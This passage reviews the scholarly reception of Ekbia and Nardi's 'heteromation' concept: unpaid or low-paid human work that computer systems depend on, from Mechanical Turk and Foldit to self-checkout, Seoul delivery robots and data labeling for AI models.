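Ekbia and Nardi answer that the rewards, which they and Šabanović called "compelling but sparse", hide the work. In 2017 Nardi and Ekbia also wrote that people are "seduced" into gaming and social media, and forced into other heteromated labor such as self-service. They are right that enjoyment doesn't settle the matter. A musician may love performing and still deserve a share of the ticket money. If a company sells what people make for fun, it is reasonable to ask whether those people should get some of the proceeds.

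The claim that rewards hide the work needs evidence in each case, because otherwise any satisfied user can be dismissed as fooled. The claim is weak for Foldit, whose players know they are helping scientists and have often seen their contribution acknowledged. Tribunal judges also knew they were judging other players, even if they didn't think of it as a job. The claim hardly applies to Mechanical Turk, where workers knew they were working and objected to the pay.

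The answer is most plausible for social media, where users may know that a company sells advertising without knowing how much their activity is worth to it. Researchers could test this by telling users what the company earns from them and seeing whether they ask for payment, post less or change nothing. If most changed nothing, the objection based on users' enjoyment would be stronger, though some might stay only because their friends are there.

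## How was the paper received, and which criticisms hold?

Ekbia and Nardi did much of the early work with the idea of heteromation themselves. In 2015 they applied it to robots and to big data, each time with other co-authors. Nardi and Caitlin Lustig's study of Bitcoin, *Algorithmic Authority*, also first appeared that year, though the online copy is dated 2022. The most detailed outside criticism began in late 2017 and concerns their book, so some of it doesn't apply to the 2014 paper.

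In *Algorithmic Authority*, Lustig and Nardi describe heteromation as "a reversal of automation". Automation uses computers to do expensive or difficult tasks for people, whereas heteromated systems use people to do tasks for computers. Lustig and Nardi also suggest that heteromation differs from other badly paid work because software organizes and manages the workers, then runs computations on what they produce.

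The League of Legends Tribunal meets this condition, because an algorithm turned players' verdicts into penalties. An aide coaxing a nursing home resident toward PARO doesn't meet it, because the robot neither assigns the aide's work nor processes the results. Ekbia and Nardi could have used the condition to keep their concept narrow, but in the book they made the concept much wider.

### The 2017 book

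In 2014 Ekbia and Nardi defined heteromation as a kind of technology. Their later book, *Heteromation, and Other Stories of Computing and Capitalism*, redefines it as a way of making money, in which companies use computer networks to gain economic value from people who work for little or no pay. They call it a "logic of accumulation", meaning a regular method by which the owners of capital get more of it. In *Pity the Poor Engineer*, a review for the European Journal of Communication, O'Hara quotes a passage that contrasts heteromation, which works by drawing people in, with "accumulation by dispossession", the geographer David Harvey's term for growing rich by taking things away from people.

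Nardi and Ekbia present heteromation as capitalism's latest way of reducing labor costs. A company that relies on its users' reviews pays no wages for them and owes the reviewers nothing when they fall ill or grow old.

The book sorts this work into five kinds: communicative, cognitive, creative, emotional and organizing labor. Posting on social media is communicative labor, for example, and using PARO to help care for someone is emotional labor. Nardi and Ekbia noticed that these kinds overlapped with the categories in a report by the McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm. The institute had estimated that machines could do at least 30 percent of the activities in about 60 percent of occupations. Nardi and Ekbia objected that the debate about automation left out the work people were already doing alongside machines for little or no pay.

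The wider definition covers cases that the 2014 wording would miss. In Brazil, for example, kiosks in shops and offices offer banking to people who live far from cities. The kiosks are supposed to be self-service, but shop owners and internet café workers help customers use them, make repairs and give advice. As Irani recounts the case, these helpers get no share of the value the bank gains, and say they take part out of civic feeling and because they value their relationships with others. The 2014 definition excludes them because they aren't the kiosk's end users, even though the kiosk depends on them much as PARO depends on nursing staff.

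The claim that this way of making money is new is harder to support. Irani compares heteromation with the trade in matsutake mushrooms, which the anthropologist Anna Tsing studied. Hobbyists and small traders pick the mushrooms in burnt forests, partly because they love being there, and merchants package them for expensive shops in Japan. The merchants profit from the forest fires and the pickers' free weekends without having brought about either. Irani doesn't offer the comparison as an objection, but it suggests that companies can profit from people's enthusiasm without computers. The scale seems new, and so does the use of software to manage so many small contributions, which Lustig and Nardi had singled out.

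### Reviews of the book

Janine Berg (2017), an economist at the International Labour Organization, opened her review with two unsuccessful American lawsuits. In 2015, Gabriela Rojas-Lozano sued Google over reCAPTCHA, a test in which people type out text from images to prove that they are human. The test showed two images, but Rojas-Lozano alleged that security required only one, and that by typing out the other, users were unknowingly transcribing text for Google Maps and other products without pay. In the other lawsuit, people who had written reviews for Yelp claimed the minimum wage for their time.

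If the allegation was right, reCAPTCHA fits the 2014 definition unusually well, because Google passed a task to end users who didn't realize they were working. It also shows that each person's grievance can be small, since typing an extra word takes only a few seconds. The words become valuable only when a company combines millions of them. A claim for the minimum wage suits such a small contribution badly, even though each one adds to the total value.

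Irani's review is mostly favorable. She credits Ekbia and Nardi with linking activities that researchers usually study apart, under names such as "playbor" (play that is also labor) and "ghost work" (the hidden human work behind AI). The 2014 paper deserves some of this credit too, since its cases already included a microwork site, a science game and social media. But this approach also groups together people who have little in common except that a system depends on them, such as a Mechanical Turk worker on $2 an hour and a Foldit player with a credit in Nature. A remedy for one may be useless to the other.

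Although Irani had studied in Nardi's department, she made two substantial criticisms of the paper. The first is that Ekbia and Nardi neglected feminist scholarship and scholarship on race. She argues that societies tend to give work they consider menial to women and racial minorities. Early computing separated the scientists, who got the credit, from the human "computers", who did the calculations, and she thinks Mechanical Turk extended that division. She also cites Lisa Nakamura, who described how Black women did unpaid moderation for Twitter when they reported their own harassment. This complicates Ekbia and Nardi's view that people take part for emotional satisfaction, since women don't report threats for that reason.

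This criticism also applies to the 2014 paper's abstract, which describes the people involved only as "end users" and a "large population of human beings". It adds to the doubt about whether the people drawn back in are the same ones automation drove out.

In her other criticism, Irani approves of the call in the book's chapter on utopias to take food, housing and care out of the market, but objects that Ekbia and Nardi argue mainly with economists and business writers and ignore the movements already fighting for such changes. For example, they dismiss indigenous movements as "disconnected" and "doomed". Irani responds with the example of Standing Rock, where campaigners against an oil pipeline used media, environmental reports and alliances with other movements. Her criticism holds against the book's proposals, but it doesn't affect the 2014 argument about how computer systems use people.

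O'Hara, a researcher at the University of Southampton, called the book "beautifully written" and its central idea simple and original. He objects that Ekbia and Nardi treat capitalism as always bad and its customers as dupes. He argues that people buy a billion smartphones a year, perhaps because they want them. He also complains that engineers will learn from the book what is wrong with the present system but not how to get to a better one.

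O'Hara is partly right about choice. As he grants, Ekbia and Nardi recognize that much of this labor is voluntary, but they give little weight to the possibility that users understand the bargain and accept it. Still, people can knowingly accept an unfair bargain, as many Mechanical Turk workers did.

O'Hara's best example is the Roomba. Ekbia and Nardi count tidying up for the robot as heteromated labor. O'Hara replies that people also tidy up before a human cleaner arrives, and nobody thinks the cleaner is exploiting them. This is a good reason not to treat all preparation as exploitation, but it doesn't refute the technical point that a machine sold as autonomous needs help. The Roomba also isn't one of the four cases in the 2014 abstract.

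### Narrower and wider uses

Some later researchers studied one part of heteromation closely. Moradi and colleagues studied self-checkout, which they call "pseudo-automation" because it moves a task from an employee to an unpaid customer without automating it. They asked what happens to the employees who remain. The 2014 abstract leaves out these employees, since it describes only people whom machines drive out and then draw back in.

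The researchers interviewed 22 cashiers from 15 US states. They found the first ten through a workers' rights organization and an online forum for retail workers. These cashiers might have been unusually hostile to self-checkout or to management, so the researchers recruited the other 12 through a Facebook advertisement. They noticed no meaningful difference between the two groups.

Cashiers said that fixing problems and policing shoppers at self-checkout often turned customers into adversaries. To avoid conflict, cashiers blamed the machine, or watched customers while appearing to be extra helpful. Some still preferred this job because it was easier or more varied than working at a register. A store that hands work to its customers therefore also creates new work for its staff, which managers can easily overlook because much of it consists of staying pleasant.

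The interviews can't show how many jobs the machines eliminated, because everyone in the sample had kept theirs. But one store manager who asked for someone to replace a retired colleague was told, as a joke, "Here's your third employee," and got a self-checkout machine instead.

Qin and Cheon (2026), in *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, narrow the idea by separating invisible work from invisible labor. They reviewed 313 papers on labor and workers from research on how people use computers, and found that some researchers used "labor" for almost any effort, including managing a personal budget or coordinating with others during a COVID-19 lockdown. Qin and Cheon reserve "labor" for work that produces value for a business. For example, a flight attendant's smile becomes labor when the airline uses it to attract passengers. They treat heteromation as labor of this kind, in which companies profit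 from things that consumers seem to do voluntarily, such as writing reviews.

This distinction is useful because it stops heteromation from covering every unnoticed effort that keeps a system going, but it is harder to apply. Qin and Cheon list volunteers maintaining open-source software among the cases where "labor" just means effort, but many companies build products on that software.

Marx's theory of exploitation also raises a problem for Ekbia and Nardi. In that theory, work is exploitative when workers have to produce a surplus for someone else in order to live, whatever they are paid. People who review restaurants for fun are under no such pressure, so Ekbia and Nardi need a separate argument about fairness to show that a company should share what it earns from the reviews.

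Qin and Cheon also discuss a study relevant to whether enjoyment hides the work, in which the sociologist Michael Burawoy described how machine-shop workers made a game of beating their quotas. The workers really enjoyed the game, which also helped the owners get more work out of them. So Ekbia and Nardi can argue that companies benefit from users' enjoyment without showing that the enjoyment is false.

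David Nemer has instead stretched the idea. In *The Human Infrastructures of Misinformation*, Nemer and Marks (2024) applied it to people who spread disinformation in Brazil. In 2025, Nemer and Sobral applied it to AI in general. Their examples include people who label data for self-driving cars, check facts or moderate posts, often through platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Appen. Most of these people are poorly paid workers, very different from the "end users" in the 2014 paper.

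Nemer and Sobral also disagree with the 2014 abstract about why this work exists. In the abstract, people come back because one technology fills a gap that another has left. In a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, Nemer and Sobral write that ghost work "is not merely the result of labor arbitrage or technological gap-filling". They say global inequality and platforms that undervalue certain kinds of labor also sustain it.

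### Is the human work temporary?

Heteromation should shrink as machines improve if people only fill gaps in what machines can do, but it may continue if companies use people because it is profitable. The 2014 abstract is closer to the first explanation, and the 2017 book to the second. In *Keynes's grandchildren and Marx's gig workers*, Ekbia and Nardi (2019) set out "why human labour still matters", pointing to hidden ways in which people create value.

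AI models depend on a lot of human work. Rani and Williams (2026), in *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy*, call AI "a system of heteromation" and describe what people do for a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Developers train the model on text from the internet, and human moderators remove harmful material that automatic filters miss. Workers then write good answers to difficult prompts for the model to imitate. Others rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and developers use these rankings to train it to give answers people prefer.

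Rani and Williams, who work at the International Labour Organization, also report on its 2022 and 2023 surveys of data workers in India and Kenya. Kenyan workers earned $1.10 an hour on microwork platforms and at outsourcing companies. In India, platform workers earned $3.90 an hour and outsourcing workers only $2.20, even though the latter typically had formal contracts. Around half of the data workers in both countries had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They averaged more than 40 hours a week, which is full-time work. Some content moderators had to finish a task every 50 seconds.

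These surveys are good evidence that AI companies have relied on cheap labor, but they can't show whether the work will last. They are more than three years old, and a single round doesn't reveal whether the work is growing or shrinking.

Much of this labor is probably temporary. Moradi and colleagues cite research by Janet Vertesi and others on "pre-automation", in which companies hire outside workers without benefits while investing in technology to replace them. The companies then use data about these workers to train that technology. AI developers can also have one model rank another's answers, which replaces some of the work that Rani and Williams describe. Amazon's closure of Mechanical Turk fits this trend, though some of the site's tasks may have gone to outsourcing companies instead of machines.

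Low wages can delay such changes. Qin and Cheon observe that people keep doing tasks that machines can't yet do, or can't do as cheaply. As a rough example, a worker who earns $1.10 an hour and finishes a task every 50 seconds earns about 1.5 cents per task. Running a small language model on a short text now costs much less than that, so low wages no longer keep simple text labeling from being automated. A company that still pays people to do it probably wants something else, such as a check on the model's mistakes or a real person's opinion.

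A study of delivery robots in Seoul suggests that temporary and lasting work can exist side by side. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) observed robots in two districts for more than 120 hours and interviewed operators and shop staff. Operators followed the supposedly autonomous robots on foot, wearing casual clothes and face masks to blend in. In the morning they drove the robots by hand to their waiting places. When customers collected their orders, the operators hid in nearby buildings and came out only if someone had trouble.

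Shop staff had extra work too. A human delivery rider comes in to collect the order, but staff had to carry the food out to the robot and load it. They also had to split large orders among several robots, and if they took too long, an app kept beeping and they got a phone call.

The operators' work may well be temporary, since both districts were test sites and the robot companies have a clear reason to stop paying people to follow their machines. The shop staff's work could last longer because the robot companies don't pay for it, so they would save no wages by automating it. The same is true of customers' work at a self-checkout. Companies therefore have less reason to replace unpaid labor than paid labor, though convenience also matters. The clothing chain Uniqlo, for instance, now uses checkouts that read radio tags, so its customers no longer have to scan anything.

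People may also move to a new task when a machine takes over the old one, as Foldit's players did. Even if AI could take over most data labeling, social media companies would still need their users to post, because they hardly depend on users for tasks machines can't do. A program can write a convincing holiday update, but people want to know what their own friends did.
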